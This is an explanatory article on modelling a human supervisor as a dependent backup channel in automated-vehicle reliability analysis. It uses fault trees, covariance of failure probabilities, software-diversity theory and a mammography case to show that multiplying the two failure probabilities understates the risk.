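# Modeling a human supervisor as a dependent channel in automated-vehicle reliability analysis

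## What does it mean to count a human as a backup channel?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Many of these vehicles still rely on a supervisor, a person in the vehicle whose job is to act if the automation fails. In a test vehicle, the supervisor is a safety driver, a trained employee. In a privately owned car, the supervisor is a monitoring user, usually the owner, who has switched on a feature that steers and controls speed but must keep watching the road.

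Reliability analysis estimates how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail. When a part has a backup and their failures are independent, the standard method is to multiply the two failure probabilities. If the main part fails once in ten thousand uses and the backup once in a hundred, both will fail together about once in a million uses. Independence may not hold for a car and its driver. Glare that blinds a camera can also blind a person, and a person who has seen the software cope for months may no longer be watching closely. Gardner Business Media's *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers* reports that in 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a pedestrian while its backup driver was watching a television program on her phone.

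### Channels, demands and AND gates

A channel is one of two or more parts of a system, each of which can prevent an accident on its own. Redundancy means having more channels than the job needs. A demand is an occasion on which at least one channel has to work. For a vehicle, a demand is a traffic situation, such as a child stepping off the curb, that will end in harm unless the automation or the person acts correctly. A joint failure occurs when both fail on the same demand.

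Designers of automated vehicles already use the term "channel" for machines. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) describes an architecture with a nominal channel, which drives the vehicle, and a simpler redundant channel, which takes over if the nominal one fails. The "safety supervisor" in the title is the redundant channel, which is fully automated. Counting a human as a backup channel means giving a person the role of that redundant channel.

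Redundancy is appealing partly because it reduces the amount of testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety analysis behind a BMW system that lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, the car has three sensors for detecting pedestrians and brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 encounters per 100,000, after allowing for the small sample. Testing the car as a single unit, without separate sensor data, would require about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, a hundred times as much data.

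That saving depends on the independence assumption. Werling and colleagues justify the assumption by the sensors' different technologies (camera, lidar and radar), but they use it only for a first analysis and address dependent performance in a separate, later step of their framework. This justification is weaker for a camera and a human eye, because both need visible light.

Analysts draw redundant systems as fault trees, a method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out in its *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981). A fault tree starts from one undesired event, the top event, and works backwards to its causes through logic gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. In the handbook's example of an AND gate, a plant loses its onsite DC power only if both diesel generators and the battery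 fail. For a supervised vehicle, the top event might be "vehicle hits pedestrian", above an AND gate with two inputs, "automation fails to respond" and "supervisor fails to respond". Human errors are ordinary entries in a fault tree. One of the handbook's illustrations is a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because its attendant, who counts as part of the system, gave an untimely command.

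According to the handbook, an AND gate "implies nothing whatsoever about the antecedents of the input faults", so its inputs may be dependent. Where the first failure changes the conditions for the second, the analyst should define the second input as "input B given the occurrence of A". The handbook's example is a standby unit that switches in after the main unit has failed. A supervisor has a similar role, so the proper label for the human input is "supervisor fails to respond, given that the automation has failed". NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) similarly tells analysts to break an event down further when they cannot show that it is independent of the others, for instance because two systems share a power supply. Analysts should therefore either justify assuming independence or look for shared causes.

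### Who the human channel is

The usual vocabulary for human roles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Levels 2 and 3 differ in what the person must do.

At Level 2 the vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates, and the person is a monitoring user. A one-page chart from SAE International (2021) states the duty as "You must constantly supervise". In the more detailed table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver decides whether it is appropriate to engage the system, intervenes as necessary, and takes over the entire driving task immediately whenever the situation requires it. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, drivers always remain responsible for the vehicle and must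 permanently monitor the road environment and the system. The user therefore has to notice a problem, such as the car drifting towards a barrier, even if no alarm sounds.

At Level 3 the automation performs the whole driving task under limited conditions, and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who must drive when the feature issues a takeover request. The key factor is then the time budget, the interval between the start of the event and the impending crash. *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, cites research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a driver to take over comfortably. If the user does not respond, the vehicle may have a further fallback. The use cases in the 2021 edition of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, published jointly by SAE and the standards body ISO, include a vehicle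 that stops in its lane. But the automation can request a takeover only if it has detected its own problem. When it fails silently, that is, without warning, a Level 3 user may be reading, which the role permits. The user is therefore a backup only for failures that the automation gives warning of, and so is not a supervisor in the sense used for the other two roles.

People in the field do blur this line. *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles From Design to Deployment* (2021), by the US research organization MITRE, describes Level 3 as requiring a human to monitor, which is SAE's Level 2 duty. The mistake doesn't affect MITRE's main complaint that vendors often assume a human can serve as the backstop for detecting and responding to hazards. MITRE holds that human drivers cannot do this reliably.

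Safety drivers are a different case, since they supervise prototypes that may one day need no human. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) gives them the duties of anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. The safety driver must watch throughout, as the monitoring user must, but has also been trained in the limits of that particular system, has no other responsibility during the test, and in early testing should have a second person on board.

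To succeed, any of these people has to notice the problem, decide what to do, and do it in time. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly split the safety driver's task into staying vigilant, recognizing the events that call for intervention, and intervening properly. In the fault tree, an OR gate goes under the human input because a failure at any step loses the channel. When the steps' failure probabilities are small, they roughly add. A supervisor who fails to notice on 5 demands in 1,000, notices but decides wrongly on 3, and decides correctly but acts too late on 2 has a failure probability of 0.01.

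SAE's levels of driving automation don't measure how likely a human is to prevent a crash. SAE International uses "role" to mean what the system's design expects of a person, regardless of what the person does, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Legal responsibility doesn't measure that likelihood either, because it only determines who answers for a crash. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European road-safety group's automation specialist complains that the human remains "100% legally responsible" while the car takes over more of the task.

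The legal roles at the higher levels are also not yet settled. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under a UN notice of July 30 (2026), the draft regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. Motoring clubs want a transparent definition, the same in every jurisdiction, of what a "driver" or "fallback user" must do (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

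### Separate, joint and conditional probabilities

The four quantities below use A for the event that the automation fails on a demand and S for the event that the supervisor fails on the same demand.

- P(A) is the share of all demands on which the automation fails.
- P(S) is the share of all demands on which the supervisor fails. On most demands the automation copes, so the person's failure there is hypothetical: the person would not have coped alone.
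- P(A and S) is the joint failure probability, the share of demands on which both fail.
- P(S | A), read "the probability of S given A", is the conditional failure probability. It is the share of the automation's failures on which the supervisor fails too.

The general rule for an AND gate with two inputs is

P(A and S) = P(A) × P(S | A).

If the two failures are independent, the automation's failure doesn't change the supervisor's chance of failing, so P(S | A) equals P(S) and the rule reduces to the independence product, P(A) × P(S). The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives both formulas and uses playing cards to show how much their results can differ. In two draws from a pack, the chance of at least one ace is 0.149, and the chance of at least one king is the same. The product is 0.022, almost twice the true chance of holding both, which is 0.012 because drawing an ace leaves only one card that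 could be a king. For a vehicle and its supervisor, the concern is that the product understates the chance that both fail.

As a running example with invented numbers, suppose the automation fails on a demand with probability 0.0001 and the supervisor, assessed alone, fails with probability 0.01. Out of a million demands, the automation fails on 100. If the supervisor is as reliable on those 100 as on all the others, one of them ends in a joint failure. That is the same one-in-a-million probability we get by treating the two failures as independent and multiplying their probabilities.

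### From failures per demand to accidents per mile

Vehicles on public roads record miles and hours, but nobody counts demands, so fleets report rates rather than probabilities of failure per demand. A diesel generator can fail in both ways. It may fail to start when an operator calls on it, which is counted per demand, or it may start and then break down, which is counted per hour of running. The *Fault Tree Handbook* puts typical failure rates for active components, such as relays and valves that open and close, above 1 in 10,000 per demand, or above 3 in 10 million per hour. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often the demands come.

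For a supervised vehicle the conversion is

accidents per mile = demands per mile × P(A) × P(S | A).

The first two factors together give the rate of automation failures, which a developer can try to count. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, state the same relation for test vehicles, saying that the total rate of observed failures includes the automation's failure rate times the rate at which the supervisor fails to handle those failures. The supervisor's "rate" has to be a proportion of automation failures, because multiplying two per-mile rates would give a meaningless figure per square mile. The product is only part of the total, since a supervisor can also cause a crash by grabbing the wheel when nothing was wrong.

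Suppose that in the running example a demand arises every 10 miles. The automation then fails once in 100,000 miles, and with a conditional failure probability of 0.01 there is one accident in 10 million miles. On a quieter road, with a demand every 100 miles, the same car and person would have one accident in 100 million miles, even though neither channel has improved.

The formula also explains why engineers can accept automation that fails fairly often. Werling and colleagues give an illustrative target of one failure per 1,000 hours of driving for a lane-keeping system. This would be an alarming accident rate, and it is tolerable as a rate of automation failures only because the steering forces are limited and the driver will probably correct the drift, that is, because P(S | A) is low.

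### When is one in a million wrong, and by how much?

Dependence is any difference between P(S | A) and P(S). Statisticians express its effect on the joint probability as a covariance, while nuclear engineers grade it in levels or use a beta factor, the fraction of one channel's failures assumed to disable the other channel too. Koopman and Osyk allow for dependence qualitatively, in their three conditions for a credible safety argument about road testing. Two concern the supervisor, who must be alert enough to respond in time and must handle the failures adequately. The third is that the automation's failures be of a kind and frequency that a human can effectively supervise, which a supervisor's score on demands in general cannot establish.

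A joint failure requires the automation to fail, so in the running example it can happen on at most 100 demands in a million. The rate reaches that limit if the supervisor fails every time the automation does. It is then a hundred times the independence product, with an accident every 100,000 miles instead of every 10 million. At the other extreme, the supervisor's lapses never coincide with the automation's failures, and there are no joint failures.

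Both extremes are compatible with a supervisor whose overall failure probability is 0.01. In a million demands, that supervisor fails 10,000 times. In the worst case, 100 of those failures coincide with the automation's 100 failures, and the other 9,900 occur among the 999,900 demands that the automation handled. An assessor who tested the supervisor only on demands that the automation handled would measure a failure probability of 1 in 101 instead of 1 in 100, and could not tell from this that the supervisor fails whenever the automation does.

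## Why does multiplying the two failure probabilities understate the risk?

The best argument for multiplying is that people and software work differently. A vision system may fail to recognize a pedestrian in a carnival costume whom any driver would see at once. A driver may miss an ordinary pedestrian while adjusting the radio, a distraction that doesn't affect the software. If each channel's failures fall on demands that the other handles correctly, they will coincide only by chance, if at all, and multiplying the probabilities will give the right joint risk or even overstate it.

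In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the target is one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving, and using separate sensing systems reduces the test data needed from about a billion examples to about 100,000. This saving depends on the systems' joint failure probability being at most c times the product of their individual failure probabilities, where c is a constant. An analyst who simply multiplies the failure probabilities of a car and its driver assumes that c is 1.

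Reliability engineers have made a similar argument about functional diversity, the practice of building a system from subsystems that use different inputs and physical principles. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999) modeled such systems in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* and found it rather unrealistic to claim that the subsystems fail independently. They thought the failures were more likely to be positively correlated. Different working principles protect against a broken part that both channels would otherwise share, but some demands can still be hard for both.

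### The covariance term

Suppose that demands come in types, and let x stand for one type, such as "pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at dusk". Three quantities describe each type:

- p(x) is the share of all demands that are of type x.
- a(x) is the probability that the automation fails on a demand of type x.
- s(x) is the probability that the supervisor fails on a demand of type x.

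The overall failure probabilities are averages of these, weighted by how common each type is: P(A) = Σ p(x)a(x) and P(S) = Σ p(x)s(x).

Now grant the argument for multiplying as much as it could reasonably ask, and assume that on any given type of demand the two channels do fail independently. The probability that both fail on a demand of type x is then a(x)s(x), and over all demands

P(A and S) = Σ p(x)a(x)s(x).

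This is the average of a product, which generally differs from the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance of the two failure probabilities across demands:

P(A and S) = P(A) × P(S) + Cov(a, s),

where Cov(a, s) = Σ p(x)[a(x) − P(A)][s(x) − P(S)].

A type of demand adds to the covariance if both channels do worse on it than their own averages or both do better, and subtracts if one does worse and the other better. If either channel is equally likely to fail on every type, the covariance is zero. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, stress how strong this assumption is. To defend multiplying the two probabilities, an analyst has to argue either that the assumption holds for at least one channel or that the positive and negative contributions to the covariance cancel.

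Dividing the formula by P(A) gives the conditional failure probability:

P(S | A) = P(S) + Cov(a, s) / P(A).

Because P(A) is tiny, even a very small covariance can raise P(S | A) a great deal. P(S | A) is also an average of s(x), with each type of demand weighted by the share of automation failures it produces. A supervisor's score on demands in general therefore uses the wrong weights for estimating P(S | A).

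### Programs written by separate teams

The theory comes from software engineering, where developers who needed very reliable software sometimes had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the teams' mistakes would be unrelated. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what to expect if the separation is perfect. They imagined a population of programmers and defined, for each input, the proportion whose programs would fail on it, which later writers call the input's difficulty. Two programs drawn at random from the same population share one difficulty function, so a(x) and s(x) are identical and the covariance becomes a variance. This variance is positive unless practically every input is equally difficult, so on average, even perfectly separate teams write programs that fail together more often than the product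 predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Both coins are tossed under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, and multiplying those probabilities gives 0.25, but the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but if one lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favors tails, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly, a failure of the automation is evidence that the demand was hard.

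The coins differ from independence by only 4%, but the gap is much wider when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an invented example with five possible demands, one of which makes up 99% of the total and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, but multiplying their individual probabilities gives 0.0000336, which is about 110 times too low. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical population of programs that fail with an average probability of 0.0002, and combine several of them by majority vote. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when the variation in difficulty is included.

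Experimental evidence supports this. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million test cases. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the results firmly ruled out independence, because versions failed together too often. Even so, systems in which three versions vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some of them were worse than some single versions. Dependence usually removes only part of the benefit of a second channel. These results are averages over many pairs. In a particular pair, as Salako and Strigini point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (2013), the failures may never coincide, or one program may fail every time the other does. Likewise, a fleet average is weak evidence about one driver with one software release.

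The proof that the covariance cannot be negative assumes that both channels are drawn from the same population, which is hardly true of a driver and a computer. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance of these functions replaces the variance and can have either sign. It is negative if what is hard for one channel tends to be easy for the other, and both then fail together less often than the product of their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one for data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, though Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. They saw no way to justify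 assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

For a supervised car, the product is usually too low because darkness, clutter, short warning and other shared causes make a demand harder for nearly anything that has to see and react. This is a judgment about traffic, and no theorem determines whether the product understates or overstates the risk.

### Ordinary and hard demands

In the running example, the automation fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the supervisor on 1 in 100. Suppose 99% of demands are ordinary and 1% are hard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes on a wet road at night. On ordinary demands, the automation fails with probability 0.00001 and the supervisor with probability 0.005. On hard demands, these probabilities rise to 0.00901 and 0.505. The numbers are invented so that their averages match the overall rates above. In a million demands, we would expect the following:

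| | Ordinary demands | Hard demands | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Automation failures | 9.9 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Supervisor failures | 4,950 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| Joint failures | 0.05 | 45.50 | 45.55 |

The joint failure probability is about 0.0000456, more than 45 times the independence product, even though the channels fail independently within each class. This is because 90% of the automation's failures occur on hard demands, where the supervisor fails about half the time. When the automation fails, the supervisor therefore fails with probability 0.456 rather than 0.01. With a demand every 10 miles, an accident occurs about every 220,000 miles rather than every 10 million, as the product implies. The supervisor is still worth having, because accidents would rise from 46 to 100 per million demands without one.

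Multiplying can also overstate the risk, if the supervisor is more reliable on hard demands than on ordinary ones. With the same figures for the automation, a supervisor might fail on 0.0101 of ordinary demands, through boredom, but on only 0.0001 of hard ones, because strange situations get people's attention. The supervisor's average is still 0.01, but the joint probability is about 0.00000011, roughly a ninth of the product.

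However, multiplying the probabilities can understate the risk by far more than it can overstate it. The product predicts one joint failure per million demands, so a negative covariance can remove at most one, while a positive covariance can add as many as 99.

Dividing demands into only two classes is crude and can hide further dependence. Suppose the hard demands are of two equally common kinds. On one kind, the automation fails with probability 0.01702 and the supervisor with probability 0.91. On the other, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.10. The averages for the hard class don't change, but the joint probability over all demands rises from 0.0000456 to 0.000078. Littlewood and colleagues split the covariance into a part that comes from differences between classes and the average covariance within classes. They expect the second part to be positive in most cases, since demands of one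 class tend to pose similar problems to both channels. The true joint probability is therefore probably higher than the sum of class-by-class products, so a regulator can treat that sum as the lowest joint failure probability a developer may claim.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to draw the classes. It sorts driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 meters per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The modeled car has no human supervisor. If it had one, the classes would also have to separate demands by how hard they are for a person, which convenient labels such as "urban" or "motorway" may not do.

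### A reader and a computer looking for cancer

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to a person working with a machine in breast cancer screening. Software marks features on a mammogram that a human reader ought to examine, and the reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The analysis covers only patients who have cancer, so a failure always means that the reader does not recall the patient.

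Their first model followed the intended procedure, in which the reader studies the films alone and then checks the software's marks. Reader and software search in parallel, and a relevant feature escapes only if both overlook it. The reader alone judges the features found. If m is the probability that the software misses the relevant features, h the probability that the reader overlooks them, and c the probability that the reader misjudges them once found, then with independent failures

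P(failure) = m × h + c × (1 − m × h).

The term m × h is an AND gate, with the same structure as a car and its supervisor. It would be convenient to use because h could come directly from the plentiful data on how readers perform without software.

Strigini and colleagues abandoned the model for several reasons. Some films are harder than others for both reader and software, so a covariance term must be added to m × h, and they did not know whether anyone could estimate it. Readers may not detect and then judge as separate steps, in which case h and c have no clear meaning. Most importantly, a reader may behave differently when using the software. In the clinic, readers can look at the film and the software's marks together, perhaps without realizing it, and the marks may then influence their judgment. If so, the reader and the software do not fail independently even on a single film.

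The replacement makes no assumption about how the software affects the reader. It uses the reader's failure probability under two conditions, after the software has failed and after it has succeeded:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds) + P(reader fails | software fails) × P(software fails).

Analysts apply this formula to each class of cases and then average the results, weighting each class by how common it is. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the method with invented figures whose orders of magnitude they consider realistic.

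| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the trial | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of cases in the field | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Software fails | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails, given that the software failed | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Reader fails, given that the software succeeded | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| Reader fails, overall | 0.143 | 0.605 |

The reader, using the software, misses a cancer with probability 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field, where fewer cases are difficult. If engineers made the software's failures ten times rarer on difficult cases, the probability in the field would fall from 0.189 to 0.171. The same improvement on easy cases would reduce it only to 0.187, even though easy cases are nine-tenths of the work.

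The reader's result depends more strongly on the software's result in difficult cases than in easy ones. In easy cases, the reader fails with probability 0.18 after a software failure and 0.14 after a success, a difference of only 0.04, so better software changes little. In difficult cases, the difference is 0.5. Strigini and colleagues call this difference an importance index. Even perfect software could not reduce the failure probability in the field below 0.166, the rate at which readers fail when the software succeeds.

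Using averages also understates the risk. In the field mix, the software fails on 0.104 of cases, and the average importance index is 0.086. Multiplying these two and adding the 0.166 gives a predicted failure probability of 0.175. The true probability is higher, at 0.189, because the software fails most often on the cases where its failure does the most harm.

### What carries over to driving

The conditional formula carries over directly. For a vehicle, the probability that a demand ends in an accident is

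P(A) × P(S | A) + P(not A) × P(harmful intervention | not A).

The second term covers a supervisor who causes a crash by overriding automation that was working correctly. In mammogram reading, the larger part of the total comes from cases where the software succeeds and the reader fails, because every decision passes through the reader. But when a car handles a demand correctly, the supervisor doesn't have to do anything. As long as harmful interventions are rare, the supervisor's effect on the total risk depends almost entirely on P(S | A).

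The joint failure probability also depends on the mix of easy and hard demands. If hard demands become 2% of the total instead of 1%, the joint failure probability in the worked example doubles, from 0.0000456 to 0.000091, although neither the car nor the person has become more likely to fail on any given demand. A conditional failure probability measured on a developer's test routes therefore has to be adjusted for the mix before it is applied to customers' roads. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, raises the same problem for vehicles without a supervisor. A low average accident probability per mile may just mean that the vehicle spends most of its time in easy conditions, and an owner who drives in a different mix may not get the safety that the manufacturer claimed. Popov proposes estimating the accident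 probability for each operating condition from the whole fleet's data, then weighting these probabilities by the individual vehicle's mix of conditions.

The failure rates from mammography do not apply to automated driving. Readers of mammograms may miss well over 10% of cancers, whereas the automation in the running example fails once in 10,000 demands, so automation failures to learn from are scarce. Time pressure also differs, because a film stays the same while the reader studies it, but a car whose automation has failed keeps moving. By the time the supervisor notices, the car may be closer to the obstacle, or pointing in a worse direction, than if the supervisor had been driving. The automation's failure therefore makes the supervisor's task harder on that demand. The covariance formula omits this effect because it assumes that the two fail independently once the type of demand is fixed,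 whereas P(A) × P(S | A) includes dependence from any source.

A high conditional failure probability can have different causes. Strigini and colleagues point out that a class with a large importance index may contain cases in which a software failure misleads the reader, or it may mix easier cases on which both succeed with harder ones on which both fail, with no influence between them. In a car, the remedy would depend on the cause. A warning or a gentler way of failing could help if the automation's failures put the supervisor in a worse position, but if both simply fail in fog, it may be better to keep the car out of fog.

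### A manual driving record is a separate error

An analysis can understate the risk by ignoring the covariance or by taking the supervisor's failure probability from manual driving, where data are plentiful. These mistakes are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect, but correcting one does not correct the other.

Suppose that a driver fails on 0.002 of demands when driving an ordinary car and would fail on 0.01 of the same demands when supervising automation. An analyst who multiplies the manual figure by the automation's failure probability of 0.0001 gets a joint probability of 0.0000002. Using the supervising figure instead raises the result fivefold, to 0.000001. That would be correct if the two failures were independent, but it is too low by a factor of more than 45 if demands divide as in the worked example. Using the manual figure and assuming independence together understate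 the risk by a factor of nearly 230.

The mammography study shows why the failure probability for manual driving is the wrong input. Strigini and colleagues distinguish three failure probabilities for a reader: without software, with software that has failed, and with software that has succeeded. These are not interchangeable. Even a reader who distrusts the software and ignores its marks may do worse than an unaided reader, because the marks are a distraction. In a car, the corresponding situations are driving manually, supervising automation that has failed, and supervising automation that is working correctly, and only the second gives P(S | A).

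The error can also go the other way, because a safety driver with special training and no task except watching might do better than the average motorist's record suggests. But even a good measurement of a supervisor's skill goes out of date. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a safety driver's chance of acting successfully depends on the mix of demands that the automation's failures create, and that mix shifts as developers change the software. An update that removes failures on easy demands leaves the supervisor with harder ones on average, so P(S | A) can rise even if the supervisor's skill stays the same.

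### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

What can an analyst say who knows P(A) and P(S) but nothing about the covariance? Probability theory alone gives

max(0, P(A) + P(S) − 1) ≤ P(A and S) ≤ min(P(A), P(S)).

In the running example, these extremes are 0 and 100 joint failures per million demands, and at the upper extreme the supervisor does not reduce the risk. The constant c, by which dependence multiplies the product, can be at most 1 divided by the larger of the two failure probabilities, which is 100 here. The more reliable the supervisor looks on average, the more the product can understate the risk.

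Knowing how much difficulty varies between demands limits how far the product can understate the risk. In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini (2014) show that if two programs have the same difficulty function and the hardest demand is k times as difficult as the easiest, the joint failure probability is at most (k + 1)²/4k times the product, whatever the mix of demands. (The formula changes when failure probabilities are very high.) For about 3,000 programs written to solve a simple mathematical problem, k was 2.25, so the joint probability could exceed the product by at most 17%. With a k of 100, it could be about 25 times the product. The product is therefore only slightly too low when difficulty varies mildly, and an analyst who wants to multiply should look for evidence that no demands are drastically harder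 than the rest.

Bishop and colleagues worked out a bound for two unlike channels that needs detailed knowledge of only one. In their case, a nuclear reactor's protection system, they could estimate how often the hardware in one channel would fail on each of fewer than twenty types of demand, but they had only an average for the software in the other. The worst case is that the software's failures fall where the hardware is weakest, so they assign as many of these failures as will fit to the type of demand on which the hardware is most likely to fail, then to the next weakest type, until none are left.

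Applied to the worked example, this method gives different results depending on which channel the analyst knows well.

- If the supervisor's failure probability is known for each class, and the automation's only on average, the worst case puts all 100 automation failures among the hard demands. The supervisor fails on 0.505 of those, which gives at most 50.5 joint failures per million.
- If the automation's failure probability is known for each class, and the supervisor's only on average, the worst case puts all 10,000 supervisor failures among the 10,000 hard demands. The supervisor then fails on every one of them, which gives at most 90.1 joint failures per million.

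The actual figure in the example is 45.55, so detailed knowledge of the supervisor gives a bound only about 11% too high. Detailed knowledge of the automation, which a developer is more likely to have, leaves the bound almost as high as if there were no supervisor.

Both bounds assume that the channels fail independently within each class, and Bishop and colleagues warn that the results will be too optimistic if this assumption is wrong. For example, dividing the hard demands into two kinds raised the joint failures to 78 per million, well above the supposed maximum of 50.5, without changing any of the class averages.

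## What makes the supervisor fail when the automation fails?

A supervisor may fail along with the automation because the demand is hard for both, or because the automation's failure has made the supervisor's task harder. These two kinds of cause need different models.

### Common causes and causal chains

A common cause precedes both failures and makes each more likely. Darkness, for example, makes a pedestrian harder for both a camera and a person to see, but neither one's failure causes the other's. In a causal chain, one channel's failure makes the other's more likely, as when a car drifts without warning and leaves the driver too little time to steer back. Repairing the automation would prevent the drift, but it wouldn't help the driver see in the dark.

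The formula for joint failures therefore needs a term for each. With p(x) and a(x) as before, let s(x) now be the supervisor's failure probability on demands of type x when the automation has not failed, and s_A(x) the probability when it has. Because the automation fails so rarely, it is almost exactly true that

P(A and S) = P(A) × P(S) + Cov(a, s) + Σ p(x)a(x)[s_A(x) − s(x)].

The covariance is the contribution of common causes, and the last term is that of causal chains. Suppose that, in the earlier example with ordinary and hard demands, an automation failure raises the supervisor's failure probability from 0.505 to 0.7 on hard demands and from 0.005 to 0.02 on ordinary ones. Joint failures then rise from 45.6 to 63.3 per million demands. Of these 63.3, the independence product accounts for 1, common causes for 44.6 and causal chains for 17.7.

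An experiment that makes the automation fail on randomly chosen demands captures the causal chain but misses the tendency of real failures to occur on hard demands. In this example, the supervisor would fail on only 2.7% of the randomly chosen demands, because only 1% of demands are hard. Applying that rate to the automation's 100 real failures would predict 2.7 accidents instead of 63.3.

Four causes of dependence matter most for a supervised car.

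| Cause | Kind | What the analyst must model |
|---|---|---|
| External conditions, such as darkness or a blocked view | Common cause | Both failure probabilities for each type of demand |
| A failure that is silent, comes late or leaves the car badly placed | Causal chain | The time the supervisor has left |
| The supervisor's reliance on cues from the automation | Causal chain | How the car's behavior delays or hastens doubt |
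| One organization behind the software, training, shifts and routes | Common cause | Demands for which it prepared neither channel, and differences between organizations |

### A pedestrian neither channel can see

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 25 meters ahead. Braking hard, at 7 meters per second squared, the car needs 13.8 meters to stop. The other 11.2 meters give the automation or the driver 0.8 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin braking. If the pedestrian had appeared 50 meters ahead, the available time would have been 2.6 seconds. The van blocks the view of both the camera and the driver, so both are short of time on the same demands.

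Lower speed weakens this common cause. At 30 km/h the car brakes to a stop in 5 meters, so when a pedestrian is 25 meters ahead, there are 2.4 seconds to react before braking must start. This reduces a(x) and s(x) on the hardest demands, and therefore their covariance.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often human supervisors took over when the automation failed in a driving simulator. Forty-eight drivers, some by day and others by night, supervised a car that silently failed to handle six hazards on a city loop. Three hazards were visible from the start, such as roadworks, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 reported events, or about 15%. In a regression, the odds of taking over were about 9 times as high for visible hazards as for hidden ones, and about 15 times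 as high by day as by night.

Drivers at night trusted the car less, and their muscles were more often tensed for action, yet they still missed more hazards. The automation failed in every event by design, so the experiment provides estimates of s_A(x) but not of a(x). A developer would have to find out separately whether the software also fails more often at night.

### How much time does a silent failure leave?

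After a failure, the supervisor's chances depend mainly on a time budget:

time left = time to collision − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act).

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if nobody intervened. The time left must be enough for the car to stop or swerve.

A warning shortens the time a supervisor takes to notice a failure. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on handovers from automated to manual driving, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, although individual studies' averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the car is traveling at 100 km/h and signals the driver to take over when a collision is 7 seconds away. A driver with the average takeover time would have 4.3 seconds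 left, or about 119 meters.

In a silent failure, the driver may learn of the problem only from the car's movements, which may come late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a December 2022 crash on a well-lit urban expressway. A Level 2 car approached roadworks marked by cones and signs, gave no warning, braked and swerved only when it was close to them, and hit a works vehicle. A driver who waited for the car to react would have had almost none of the time budget left.

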